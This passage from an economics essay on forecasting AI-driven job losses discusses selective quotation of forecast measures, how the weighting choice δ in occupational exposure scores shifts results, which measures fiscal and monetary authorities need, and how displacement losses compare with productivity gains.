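With thirteen rows to choose from, people can quote whichever suits them. A union could publicize 32 million lost years of pay and an AI company could publicize 0.9% a year. This is a drawback, but people already choose between 0.9% a year, 15 million workers and 25% of work hours, usually without knowing how the figures relate. A fixed set of rows makes selective quotation easier to spot, as long as forecasters choose the thresholds before they see the results. Otherwise a forecaster could lower the threshold for commuting zones from 2% to 1% and produce a list of hard-hit cities.

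Local and occupational forecasts also invite false precision, and this objection is stronger. Most of them depend on exposure scores, which depend on choices that researchers rarely discuss. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, had seven AI models score 18,796 combinations of occupation and task, and compared the results with a widely used set of scores from 2023. The usual method gives a task 1 point if AI alone could halve the time it takes, half a point if AI would also need extra software or the ability to interpret images, and 0 otherwise:

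exposure = share of time on tasks AI can speed up alone + δ × share of time on tasks that need something more

The weight δ (delta) is normally 0.5. Suppose an office manager spends 20% of the week on the first kind of task and 40% on the second. The manager's exposure is 0.2 if δ is 0, 0.4 if it is 0.5 and 0.6 if it is 1. Mouchel and his coauthors found that this weight accounts for most of the difference between their scores and the 2023 scores, and determines which set counts more workers as exposed. They argue that data can't settle the value, because it depends on how much credit to give AI for things it can't yet do alone. They want anyone who uses such scores in policy to state the value they chose and report the results under other values.

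Forecasters should follow that advice, which is one reason to publish the number of zones above a threshold instead of a ranking of cities. The evidence supports little more than saying that no zones would cross the threshold at one pace and most would at another. Measures that don't depend on exposure scores, such as the peak rate, the loss per worker and the share leaving the labor force, are better estimates and matter more.

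Central bankers and budget officials should keep the average, but they would also use several of the other rows, even if they think the average is enough. The Federal Reserve would respond very differently to a peak of 2.5% than to one of 0.9%, particularly if the higher peak came in a recession. A budget office needs the number of people who leave the labor force, since they stop paying income tax and may claim disability benefits for decades. Neither has much use for the rows on occupations and places, which are for state governments and people who run training programs.

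The table lists only losses. A complete forecast would also report the gains, which are larger on Goldman's assumptions. The total loss of 12–32 million years of pay equals about 7–19% of one year's pay for the whole workforce. Pay makes up roughly 60% of national output, so the loss is about 4–11% of a year's output. The 15% productivity gain would recur every year once firms had fully adopted AI, and one year of it would cover even the recession figure. If the gain were only 1.4%, the lowest estimate Levy Yeyati considers, covering the losses would take three to eight years.

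The country could probably afford to compensate every displaced worker in full, but nothing requires it to. Some of the gains will come as lower prices, which help everyone, including displaced workers. Others will come as higher profits and higher pay for people who kept their jobs, which mostly don't help displaced workers. Forecasters who report the gain should also estimate how much of it will come as lower prices.
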